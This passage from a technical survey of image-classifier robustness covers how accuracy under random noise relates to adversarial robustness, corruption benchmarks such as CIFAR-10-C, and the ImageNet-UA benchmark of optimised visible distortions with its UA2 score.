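| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| About 8 in 10²⁴ | 1.00 |

A network that misclassifies one in a million noisy copies of an image would look perfect in an ordinary noise test, but its nearest error would be at an L2 distance of only 0.48. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 under L∞ allows L2 distances of up to about 6.1.

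### How well real networks fit

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how far the networks depart from the formula. For each test image, they estimated the σ at which a network gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used PGD to look for the closest error. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. For most images, the distance to the closest error they found was near the predicted distance. The adversarially trained network departed most from the prediction, with errors farther away than its accuracy in noise implied.

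Individual images can fit the formula less well. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, reasonably close to the 0.189 at which PGD found one. But an attack allowed to target any wrong class found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would get that label. So either noise causes errors on this photograph far more often than the poodle figure suggests, or the boundary near it is strongly curved.

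The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, implies a related result that holds for every classifier, however irregular its boundaries. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) linked the error rate to the distance from errors in a similar way for a simple artificial dataset.

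The theorem covers noisy images, but most attacks start from clean ones. A classifier could err only on images more than about 39 away from the photograph, with the cut-off chosen so that 1% of noisy copies fall beyond it. Most noisy copies would then lie very near an error, while the clean photograph would be about 39 away from one. For clean photographs, the argument that the two kinds of robustness go together therefore depends on the finding that real classifiers' boundaries are roughly flat at this scale.

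If robustness to noise and robustness to attack are linked, one way to move errors farther from the clean photograph is to make errors in noise extremely rare, which is hard. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15. It correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Noise as a check on defences

Measuring accuracy in noise takes no search, so it can't fail the way a gradient attack does when a defence hides its gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing, on noisy photographs. None of them improved accuracy. Other researchers had already shown that these defences merely obstructed the attacks used to test them, and testing in noise would have given their designers an early warning of this.

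A defence can also do badly in noise and still resist the attack it was designed for. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resists small L∞ changes, but it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round pixels towards black or white, like Jacobsen and colleagues' toy classifier. Rounding turns a large change to a pixel into a complete flip, so the decision boundary is far from flat. A poor result in noise is therefore a reason to test a defence harder, but it doesn't prove that the defence fails.

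### Which corruptions adversarial training helps with

The same study measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. The table compares an ordinary network, the adversarially trained one and a network trained with Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1. Each figure is an average over five corruption severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
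| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
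| Average of all 15 tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training raises average accuracy by 4.6 points, but most of that gain comes from three kinds of noise. The average gain on the other twelve corruptions is only about one point. Among the blurs, most of the gain comes from frosted glass, and accuracy falls slightly on defocus and motion blur.

Part of the adversarially trained network's loss on fog and contrast comes from the usual drop in clean accuracy, which is about eight points. That drop accounts for the gap in the mildest fog, where the ordinary network gets 94.9% right and the adversarially trained one 86.8%. The gap is much larger in the thickest fog (76.6% against 44.2%) and under the strongest contrast change (85.7% against 55.3%), so the drop in clean accuracy explains only part of it.

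Nobody had yet released an ImageNet network that was robust to PGD, so Ford's group trained an Inception v3 network on noise instead, with σ of up to 0.4, and found a similar pattern. The network's accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% under Gaussian noise and fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog.

These figures come from corruptions that the researchers applied themselves. The public ImageNet-C files are JPEGs, and compressing a noisy image alters the noise slightly. People can hardly see the difference. But under the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% on uncompressed images to 10% on the public files, so a network can evidently learn to ignore one exact kind of noise and little else. The noise-trained network had also done worse than the ordinary one in fog, but that gap nearly disappeared on the public files, mostly because the compression hurt the ordinary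 network too.

### Why fog and contrast are different

The flat-boundary argument depends on the noise having the same small spread in every direction. But lowering a photograph's contrast is deterministic. It pulls every colour value towards the average, which moves the image along one fixed line. If the colour values have a standard deviation of 0.25, halving the contrast moves the image by 0.125 × 388 ≈ 48.

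Suppose adversarial training has pushed a flat boundary out to a distance of 1. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 39, but it almost never crosses the boundary, because that would take a movement of ten standard deviations towards it. The contrast change is only a little longer, yet it crosses if just over 2% of its movement is towards the boundary. Resisting every small change therefore protects against noise but gives no such protection against a large, systematic shift. Fog has a random pattern, but the pattern varies smoothly across the picture, so its movement is also concentrated in relatively few directions.

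This explains why adversarial training needn't help with fog, but not why it makes the results worse. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency. One can write any image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves carry edges and fine texture. Networks can learn to classify from either kind alone. On ImageNet, they reach about 50% accuracy when trained and tested only on high-frequency detail that people can barely see, and over 30% when trained and tested only on low-frequency blobs of colour.

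Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly, so it mainly disturbs fine detail. Blur also affects fine detail by removing edges, as *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) explains. Fog and contrast mostly change the low frequencies. If adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad shading, it should cope better with noise and worse with fog.

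Yin and colleagues tested networks by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an L2 norm of 4. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training both made accuracy much better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the very lowest. With noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others. The researchers also filtered fine detail out of every image before it reached the network, which improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and contrast, much as adversarial training does.

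But frequency is only part of the explanation. They also trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, yet its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest. Fog always lightens a picture in a connected, cloud-like pattern, and the noise probably lacked that structure.

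The conflict may be avoidable. In the same study, networks trained with AutoAugment improved on nearly every corruption, though part of the gain may come from the brightness and contrast changes that AutoAugment applies.

### Choosing ε for corruptions

The adversarially trained network in the CIFAR-10-C table was trained to resist attacks at 8/255, a limit not chosen with corruptions in mind. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, noted that researchers disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions, and argued that the answer depends heavily on the limit, ε. With a suitable ε, ordinary Lp adversarial training improved both accuracy and calibration (how well a network's stated confidence matches its chance of being right).

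It makes sense that the best ε for corruptions would differ from the best one for attacks. Training at a larger ε moves the boundary farther out but lowers clean accuracy more, and that loss also lowers accuracy on corrupted images. By the flat-boundary formula, the first small increase in distance removes most errors in noise. Doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 at σ = 0.1 cuts the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million, so moving the boundary even farther would prevent almost no additional errors at that noise level.

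Kireev and colleagues explained that adversarial training did better than training on Gaussian noise because a noise-trained network can overfit to the particular σ it saw in training, which lowers its accuracy on other corruptions. The strength of the noise also matters. In Ford's experiments, raising the maximum σ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 81.2% to 74.7%, which is below the ordinary network's 76.3%.

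Their own method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), replaces the pixel norm with the perceptual distance LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues had already done this, but their attack takes a lot of computation to run at every training step, so RLAT solves an easier version of the problem. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, RLAT beat adversarial training under Lp limits. It also gave further gains when combined with AugMix, DeepAugment, ANT or training on restyled photographs.

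These results show that adversarial training can raise the average score on a corruption benchmark, but they are weaker evidence that it improves accuracy on fog. Because ImageNet-C is weighted towards noise and blur, a method can raise the average while losing accuracy on low-frequency corruptions such as fog, as Ford's network did on CIFAR-10-C.

### Later tests of the link

The largest later comparison, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), includes no corruptions other than random noise. It covers 229 models trained on seven datasets, including a 50-class subset of ImageNet. It measures accuracy under attack and probabilistic robustness, which is the share of random changes within a norm limit that leave the classifier's answer correct. In most cases, adversarial training improved both more than methods designed for random changes did, though those methods kept more clean accuracy.

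Robustness to attack usually brings robustness to noise, but the reverse is much less reliable. Ford's group found that noise training gave some protection against attacks. Under their formula, cutting the error rate in noise tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, increases the distance to a flat decision boundary only from 0.23 to 0.31, which suggests why the protection would be modest.

Even for noise, improving one kind of robustness can reduce the other. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to extreme worst-case images during training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method beat standard adversarial training on random perturbations, especially large ones, but was slightly less accurate under PGD attacks.

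The frequency explanation has also gained some support. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) swapped frequency bands between clean CIFAR-10 images and their attacked versions. The middle and high frequencies harmed ordinary networks most, while the low and middle ones harmed adversarially trained networks most. This would be expected if adversarial training makes a network rely more on coarse information.

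*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) tested networks on tasks where texture identifies the class. A ResNet-50 lost up to 70% of its accuracy in even the mildest ImageNet-C fog, and removing low-frequency components from the images improved the results by up to 40%. The networks had learned to use broad shading as a shortcut, and fog changes that shading. The study used ordinary training on unusual tasks, but its results support the idea that relying on low frequencies makes a network vulnerable to fog.

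Training without adversarial examples can match adversarial training on corruptions. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained networks on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour imitate the way human sight develops. Adversarial training did better on JPEG compression, but the developmental training did as well or better on most other corruptions. Contrast contributed the most of the three properties, though the comparison used only one trained network for each.

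## ImageNet-UA: corruptions chosen by an attacker

ImageNet-C adds snow to a photograph without regard to the classifier, but an attacker would search for the snowflakes most likely to make the classifier fail. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA to measure robustness to such attacks, which combine the visible distortions of a corruption benchmark with the gradient search of a norm-bounded attack.

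"UA" stands for unforeseen adversaries. Developers may not train on the attacks used for the score, so their defences have to cope with distortions they didn't prepare for. They must also let the attacker compute gradients. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) released the first version, under the same title, with six attacks. The current version has nineteen attacks and a new score. Eight "core" attacks determine the score, and developers may use the other eleven to tune their defences.

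### Searching over a distortion's settings

Each attack is a function A that takes a photograph x and a list of settings δ, and returns an altered image:

x_adv = A(x, δ)

The perturbation set contains every image that the function can produce while the settings stay within a limit:

S = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

In an ordinary norm-bounded attack, A(x, δ) is x + δ, so the settings are the pixel changes. In ImageNet-UA, a setting may be the brightness of one snowflake, or how strongly the attack blurs one block of the picture into a single colour. The norm is L∞ for some attacks and L2 for others.

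The function has to be differentiable, which means that a tiny change to a setting changes the image by a correspondingly tiny and computable amount. PGD can then work on the settings. It needs to know how the loss L responds to setting j, and the chain rule gives this as a sum over colour values:

∂L/∂δⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ) × (∂xᵢ/∂δⱼ)

Suppose a snowflake covers three colour values, and making it one unit brighter raises them by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose also that the loss rises by 3, falls by 1 and rises by 2 per unit increase in each of those values. The gradient of the loss with respect to the flake's brightness is then 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.5. It is positive, so the attack makes the flake brighter, even though raising the second value lowers the loss.

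The attack re-renders the image after every step but otherwise works like PGD on pixels. The core attacks take 80 to 100 steps on ImageNet.

An attacker can't follow gradients through most of ImageNet-C's own programs. JPEG compression, for example, rounds the numbers it stores, so a tiny change to one of them usually disappears and leaves no gradient. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore rewrote the corruptions they borrowed, and used a differentiable approximation of JPEG.

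### Snow, Pixel, Wood and the other core attacks

**Snow** starts with a grid that is almost all zeros. A filter spreads each non-zero entry into a snowflake, and the optimiser changes only those entries, so it controls each flake's brightness but not its position. The medium limit is an L2 norm of 15, so making one flake brighter leaves less brightness for the others. In the 2019 version, the optimiser also chose the direction of the snowfall. Kang and colleagues observed that the flakes became fainter during the search, and that this lighter snow exposed more errors than heavy random snow.

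**Pixel** divides the picture into square blocks and mixes each block with its own average colour, by an amount set separately for each block. The medium limit on the L2 norm of these settings is 5. If a setting of 1 means a completely averaged block, the attacker can fully average 25 blocks (√25 = 5) or half-average 100 of them (√(100 × 0.25) = 5). In a photo of a dog, the optimiser can concentrate the averaging on the dog's face, whereas random settings would put much of it on sky and grass.

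**Wood** overlays rings like those in a sawn log. The brightness of the rings at a point (x, y) follows

F(x, y) = sin( √(x² + y²) )

which rises and falls with distance from the centre. The optimiser changes the inputs to this formula by up to 0.05 at the medium limit. This moves a point to a slightly different place on the wave, so the rings bend locally. The rings themselves are apparently there before the search begins, because the random starting pattern already lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 55.7%.

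The other five core attacks are:

- **Glitch** turns the picture grey, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- **JPEG** changes the numbers with which a JPEG file describes small patches as sums of wave patterns.
- **Gabor** covers the picture with a striped noise pattern built from a sparse grid, and optimises the grid.
- **Kaleidoscope** overlays randomly coloured polygons, then adjusts each polygon's colour and the brightness of its border.
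- **Elastic** bends the picture by moving each pixel along a smooth field of arrows. It adapts StAdv, the bending attack that Laidlaw and colleagues used, and is the only one of the nineteen that was not new.

The eleven extra attacks include fog, blur, whirlpools and a set of grey "prison bars" whose pixels the attacker may change freely.

### How unrestricted the attacks are

The attacks set no direct limit on how much a pixel's value may change. If a block in the Pixel attack is half black and half white, averaging the block changes every pixel value in it by 0.5, about 32 times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. A successful result is therefore an unrestricted adversarial example by Song and colleagues' definition, if people still agree on its class.

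But the attacker is far from unrestricted. If no snowflake lands over the dog's eye by chance, the search cannot add one. The attacker also can't combine snow with wood grain, repaint the dog or swap the background. The limit on δ keeps the settings close to a default pattern and has the same mathematical form as a norm bound on pixels.

Like a pixel norm, this limit defines the perturbation set precisely, but the limits for different corruptions have no common unit. "Medium" means an L2 norm of 15 for Snow and an L∞ norm of 0.05 for Wood, and these numbers don't show whether the two distortions are equally severe for people.

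Kang and colleagues dealt with the differences between attacks by comparing a model with others trained specifically against each attack. They tested six strengths per attack and computed

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ accuracy of the model / Σ best accuracy from training against A

where both sums run over the six strengths. A model that matched the specialists would score 100, however hard the attack. The mean over six attacks gave the benchmark's original score, mUAR, and an announcement from August of that year, OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), presented UAR as a measure of defence against unanticipated attacks. The current version drops the division by specialists' accuracy, which makes the score simpler to calculate but leaves it without any correction for an unusually strong attack.

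### Calculating UA2

Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2) is the mean accuracy under the eight core attacks, each at its own limit. Higher is better. Kaufmann and colleagues define low, medium and high versions and normally report the medium one. For a ResNet-50 trained against L2 pixel changes of up to 5, the calculation, with the attacks in alphabetical order, is

(11.9 + 2.5 + 12.2 + 39.7 + 0.3 + 9.7 + 15.4 + 19.4) / 8 = 111.1 / 8 ≈ 13.9%

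The next table puts this model beside five others. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Clean | Elastic | Gabor | Glitch | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Pixel | Snow | Wood | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5 | 11.8 | 1.2 | 14.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 15.6 | 23.9 | 10.0 |
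| ResNet-50, L2 training at 5 | 56.1 | 11.9 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 39.7 | 0.3 | 9.7 | 15.4 | 19.4 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L, ordinary | 87.3 | 39.1 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 34.4 | 19.2 |
| ViT-B, L∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8 | 26.3 | 19.5 | 13.8 | 52.6 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 47.2 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 86.1 | 42.6 | 29.9 | 17.7 | 14.3 | 46.2 | 17.2 | 14.2 | 39.7 | 27.7 |

Starting the search from different random settings barely changes UA2. Over five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.04 for the L2-trained one.

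ConvNeXt-V2-L has 0.0% accuracy under a PGD attack at 4/255, yet its UA2 is almost twice that of the ResNet-50 trained against L∞ attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a classifier doesn't need to be robust to pixel-norm attacks to score well on unforeseen ones. Among adversarially trained models, the two kinds of robustness rise together.

#### Is L2 training better than L∞ training?

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because it averages 13.9% across the eight attacks, compared with 10.0% for L∞ training. The table shows that this lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained network 10.4%.

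The L2-trained network probably does better against JPEG because of the transform JPEG uses. In its standard scaling, this transform rotates a patch's list of values without stretching it, so it preserves L2 distance but not the largest single change. Limiting the transformed numbers therefore limits the L2 distance too, but individual pixels can still change by more than the L∞ training allowed.

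L2 training had a larger advantage in the 2019 results. On ImageNet-100, the best L2-trained model had an mUAR of 50.7, compared with 42.3 for the best L∞-trained model. That score included JPEG and L1 attacks, which are both similar to L2 attacks. The robustness gained from L∞ training can also be narrow. When Kang and colleagues raised the training limit from 4/255 to 32/255, UAR against the L∞ attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but mUAR fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

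On CIFAR-10, L∞ training can do better than L2 training. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, ran the eight core attacks at medium strength on two adversarially trained networks, which averaged 49.6% with L2 training and 51.4% with L∞ training. Kaufmann and colleagues found L2 ahead by 45.8% to 41.5%, but the two were almost level (51.2% and 51.5%) after training on a thousand times as many images from a generator. The best norm for training depends on the data, the training limit and the mix of attacks.

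### Random distortions and optimised ones

The benchmark's most informative experiment applied the same eight distortions with and without the search. In the unoptimised version, the settings keep their random starting values. The table also gives the mCE from ImageNet-C (lower is better).

| ResNet-50 with | Accuracy, unoptimised | mCE | UA2 (optimised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.2% | 76.7 | 1.6% |
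| AugMix | 59.1% | 65.7 | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 61.1 | 3.0% |
| Mixup (blends of two training images) | 59.9% | 69.2 | 4.8% |
| L2 training at 5 | 43.2% | 89.0 | 13.9% |
| L∞ training at 8/255 | 40.6% | 85.1 | 10.0% |

The ordinary network beats the L2-trained one by 12 points without the search, but loses by more than 12 with it. ImageNet-C, which also involves no search, ranks the two networks in the same order as the unoptimised distortions do. Someone who chose a network by its mCE would pick DeepAugment, which does little better than ordinary training once an attacker picks the settings.

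The ordinary network scores higher on the random test because it starts from a higher clean accuracy. It falls from 76.1% on clean images to 55.2%, a loss of 20.9 points, while the L2-trained network falls from 56.1% to 43.2%, a loss of 12.9. So even random distortions damage the L2-trained network less, but the difference doesn't make up for the 20 points of clean accuracy it lost through adversarial training. That loss was unusually large because this network trained at a large perturbation limit. Kireev and colleagues found that a well-chosen limit can improve accuracy on corruptions.

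The search changes the result because every gradient it follows depends on the network's sensitivity to pixels. In the chain rule above, ∂L/∂xᵢ measures how strongly the loss responds to a colour value. Adversarial training makes that response small near the training photographs, so each step of the search raises the loss less. An ordinary network responds strongly to many tiny changes, and the optimiser can combine their effects across hundreds or thousands of settings. The search removes 97% of the accuracy that the ordinary network had under random distortions, and 68% of the accuracy that the L2-trained network had.

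Even 68% is a large loss. Adversarial training covers changes of up to 5 in L2 distance, but a strong distortion can move an image much farther. Outside the range covered in training, the network may be as sensitive as any other.

#### What the search adds to each attack

The per-attack figures for an ordinary ResNet-50 vary widely around their average. The unoptimised accuracies come from a sample of 1,000 photographs, on which the network's clean accuracy was 75.2%.

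| Attack | Unoptimised | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8% | 0.1% |
| JPEG | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Pixel | 74.1% | 0.3% |
| Elastic | 62.8% | 4.4% |
| Glitch | 55.8% | 0.4% |
| Wood | 55.7% | 6.3% |
| Gabor | 47.7% | 0.9% |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3% | 0.0% |

Random polygons ruin the network's accuracy without any optimisation, so for this network Kaleidoscope is close to a very harsh corruption benchmark. By contrast, Snow's starting pattern lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, and a small vision transformer scored 0.1 points higher with the snow than without it.

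Random settings probably produce very faint snow. If so, the fall from 74.8% to 0.1% occurs both because the optimiser makes the snow stronger and because it chooses which flakes to brighten. A comparison with random snow at the full limit would separate the two effects. Without it, the table overstates the effect of choice alone for Snow, Pixel and JPEG, though the fainter flakes of the 2019 version suggest that choice matters more than strength.

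#### Random search

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested a much stronger random baseline. They replaced the gradient with a randomised search that tried 1,000 versions of each image to find one that caused an error. Accuracy was still 74.1%, compared with 7.2% under the gradient search.

A rough calculation shows why random search is much more competitive with gradient-based attacks when a distortion has few settings. Suppose a distortion has 10,000 settings, each of which can move up or down by ε, and each changes the loss by the same amount g per unit. An attacker who uses the gradient to choose the right direction for every setting can raise the loss by about 10,000 εg. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the effects cancel, and the net change is typically about √10,000 εg, or 100 εg. The best of 1,000 random tries reaches about 3.2 times that, or 320 εg, which is roughly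 a thirtieth of what the gradient makes possible. With only 100 settings, the best random try would reach almost a third of the maximum.

The paper doesn't name the network behind these two figures. It can't be the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, because that network gets only 55.2% even without a search. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a UA2 of 7.4%, so the comparison may come from the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark.

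### An average of worst cases

UA2 is partly an average-case score. For each distortion, the attacker searches for the worst settings, but the score then averages over the distortions, as if each attacker had been randomly assigned one. A real attacker could try all eight on the same photograph and submit whichever worked.

Suppose a classifier resists the Snow attack but not Wood on half of the photographs, and Wood but not Snow on the other half. Its average accuracy across the two attacks is 50%, but its union accuracy, which is its accuracy when the attacker uses the best attack for each photograph, is 0%.

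Dai and colleagues measured average and union accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the eight core attacks together with L2, L∞, StAdv and the recolouring attack ReColorAdv. Their L2-trained network scored 44.3% on average accuracy and 0.1% on union accuracy, and their L∞-trained network scored 48.7% and 1.3%. StAdv accounts for most of the low union accuracy, since the two networks classify only 0.8% and 6.3% of images correctly under that attack alone. A network can therefore have a respectable average accuracy and still have almost no protection against an attacker who can choose the method.

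### Training for attacks nobody has seen

Several methods raise UA2 above what pixel-norm training achieves. PixMix mixes training photographs with fractals and other structured pictures. MNG (meta noise generation) trains a second network to produce useful training noise. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) was designed to defend against attacks not seen in training, and it bounds its training attack by the distance between a network's activations for the original and altered images.

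| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PixMix alone | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ at 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ at 4/255 with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ at 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ at 8/255 with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNG | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | L∞ at 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | L2 at 4800/255 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
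| ImageNet-100 | PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT with variation regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

PixMix is the most attractive addition because it raises both clean accuracy and UA2. The gain from PAT is less certain. Kaufmann and colleagues report a rise from 22.6% to 26.2% in their text, but the best pixel-norm baseline in their table scores 25.0%, which leaves a gain of 1.2 points. They also describe MNG as improving on a baseline of 21.4%, although the L∞-trained network in the same table scores 39.8%.

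Ordinary progress in computer vision helped too. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from ConvNeXt-V1 mainly in its pretraining on unlabelled images and its new normalisation layer. For models of about 198 million parameters, these changes raised UA2 from 10.6% to 19.1% without adversarial training. Larger ConvNeXt-V2 models also scored higher, though with diminishing returns.

#### Keeping the outputs still

Variation regularisation, the addition in the last row of the table, penalises a network when two attacked versions of one image produce very different outputs. Dai and colleagues tested a similar penalty on the distance between the logits for the clean image and those for the attacked image. Write h for the network's logits, and x₁ and x₂ for the results of two attacks on x. If the loss changes by at most M per unit of movement in the logits, then

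loss(x₁) − loss(x₂) ≤ M × ( ‖h(x₁) − h(x)‖ + ‖h(x₂) − h(x)‖ )

This follows from the triangle inequality, because the distance between h(x₁) and h(x₂) can't exceed the sum of their distances from h(x). If neither attack can move the logits far, a network that withstands one must do nearly as well against the other.

The inequality doesn't guarantee protection against an unseen attack, because training reduces the first distance for the attack it uses but doesn't force the second to shrink too. In the experiments the second distance did shrink somewhat, and the penalty raised union accuracy over the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks from 0.1% to 5.9% for the L2-trained network and from 1.3% to 5.5% for the L∞-trained one. Penalising the response to random noise instead worked slightly better, reaching 8.4% at best, but that network's clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 78.0%.

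Dai and colleagues consider it more realistic to update a deployed network whenever a new attack appears, but the network may then lose robustness to earlier attacks. Ten further rounds of training on StAdv alone lowered an L2-trained network's accuracy under the L2 attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty in both stages, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. In tests on ten ImageNet classes, the penalty also helped with most pairs of old and new attacks. For a network trained on L2 and then on Snow, it raised accuracy under the worse of the two attacks by 7.9 points.

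*Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) points out that no theory yet predicts which attacks a given defence will cover. It also notes that most research on unforeseen attacks concerns changes people can't see, although attackers can use visible ones.

### Can people still recognise the pictures?

A visible distortion can make an image impossible to recognize, so Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether people could still label the distorted images. Paid workers saw images from 200 ImageNet classes and either picked a label from several options or marked the image as too corrupted. Four workers judged each image, and the majority answer counted.

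| Images | Correct | Too corrupted or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% |

The paper reports an average human accuracy of 91.2% on attacked images, though its eight figures average 90.8%. With either average, people lose fewer than five percentage points while the best classifier loses about 58, a difference too large for missing labels to explain.

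Glitch is the exception, because people fail on a fifth of its pictures and call 16% unreadable. A model with a perfect score would therefore be agreeing with some labels that people can no longer confirm. The best model in the results table gets 21.4% right, which is far below the point where this becomes a problem, but a future model could reach it.

The test was also easier for people than for the classifiers. The instructions told workers that one of the options was correct and discouraged them from using the "too corrupted" button. A classifier must choose among 1,000 classes without such help. The results therefore show only that the broad content survives medium-strength attacks, and high-strength attacks could hide more.

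Of the four senses of "natural", the study supports only the claim that the images keep their labels. Nobody asked the workers whether the pictures looked real, and people would notice most of these edits at once. Snow, pixelation and compression are kinds of distortion that could plausibly occur in real photos, but no camera produces a dog behind wood grain or a layer of random polygons. ImageNet-UA doesn't depend on realism, since its purpose is to test defences on a wide range of distortions.

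### DINOv2 and the strength of the search

DINOv2, a family of networks trained on a large, selected collection of unlabelled images, has the highest UA2 in the main results. The networks had no adversarial training, yet the large version kept 15.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, where other networks trained without it had essentially none. This surprised Kaufmann and colleagues, so they tested it further with Auto-PGD, the component of AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size.

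| Model | Limit | PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | With targeted Auto-PGD added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 2/255 | 16.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 4/255 | 15.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 8/255 | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 2/255 | 46.8% | 46.2% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 4/255 | 38.9% | 37.9% | 33.8% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 8/255 | 23.9% | 22.6% | 18.4% |

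DINOv2's robustness disappears completely, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 loses only a few points. The PGD column already gave reason for suspicion, because quadrupling the limit should make an attack much stronger, as it does for the ResNet-50, but DINOv2 lost only 2.3 points. PGD had evidently got stuck for reasons unrelated to the size of the limit. The first Auto-PGD run also used the cross-entropy loss, so PGD's fixed step size was probably a large part of the problem.

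All eight core attacks use the same kind of search, with a fixed step size for each attack. If PGD gets stuck on DINOv2 when it changes pixels, it may also get stuck when it changes the snowflakes in the snow attack. DINOv2's UA2 of 27.7% is therefore an upper bound, possibly a loose one. The adversarially trained ViT-B is only 1.9 points behind, so it could easily rank first under a better search. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to other models without adversarial training, such as ConvNeXt-V2. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest using AutoAttack as the pixel-norm comparison in future work, but a lasting solution would also give the eight core attacks an adaptive step size and a second loss.

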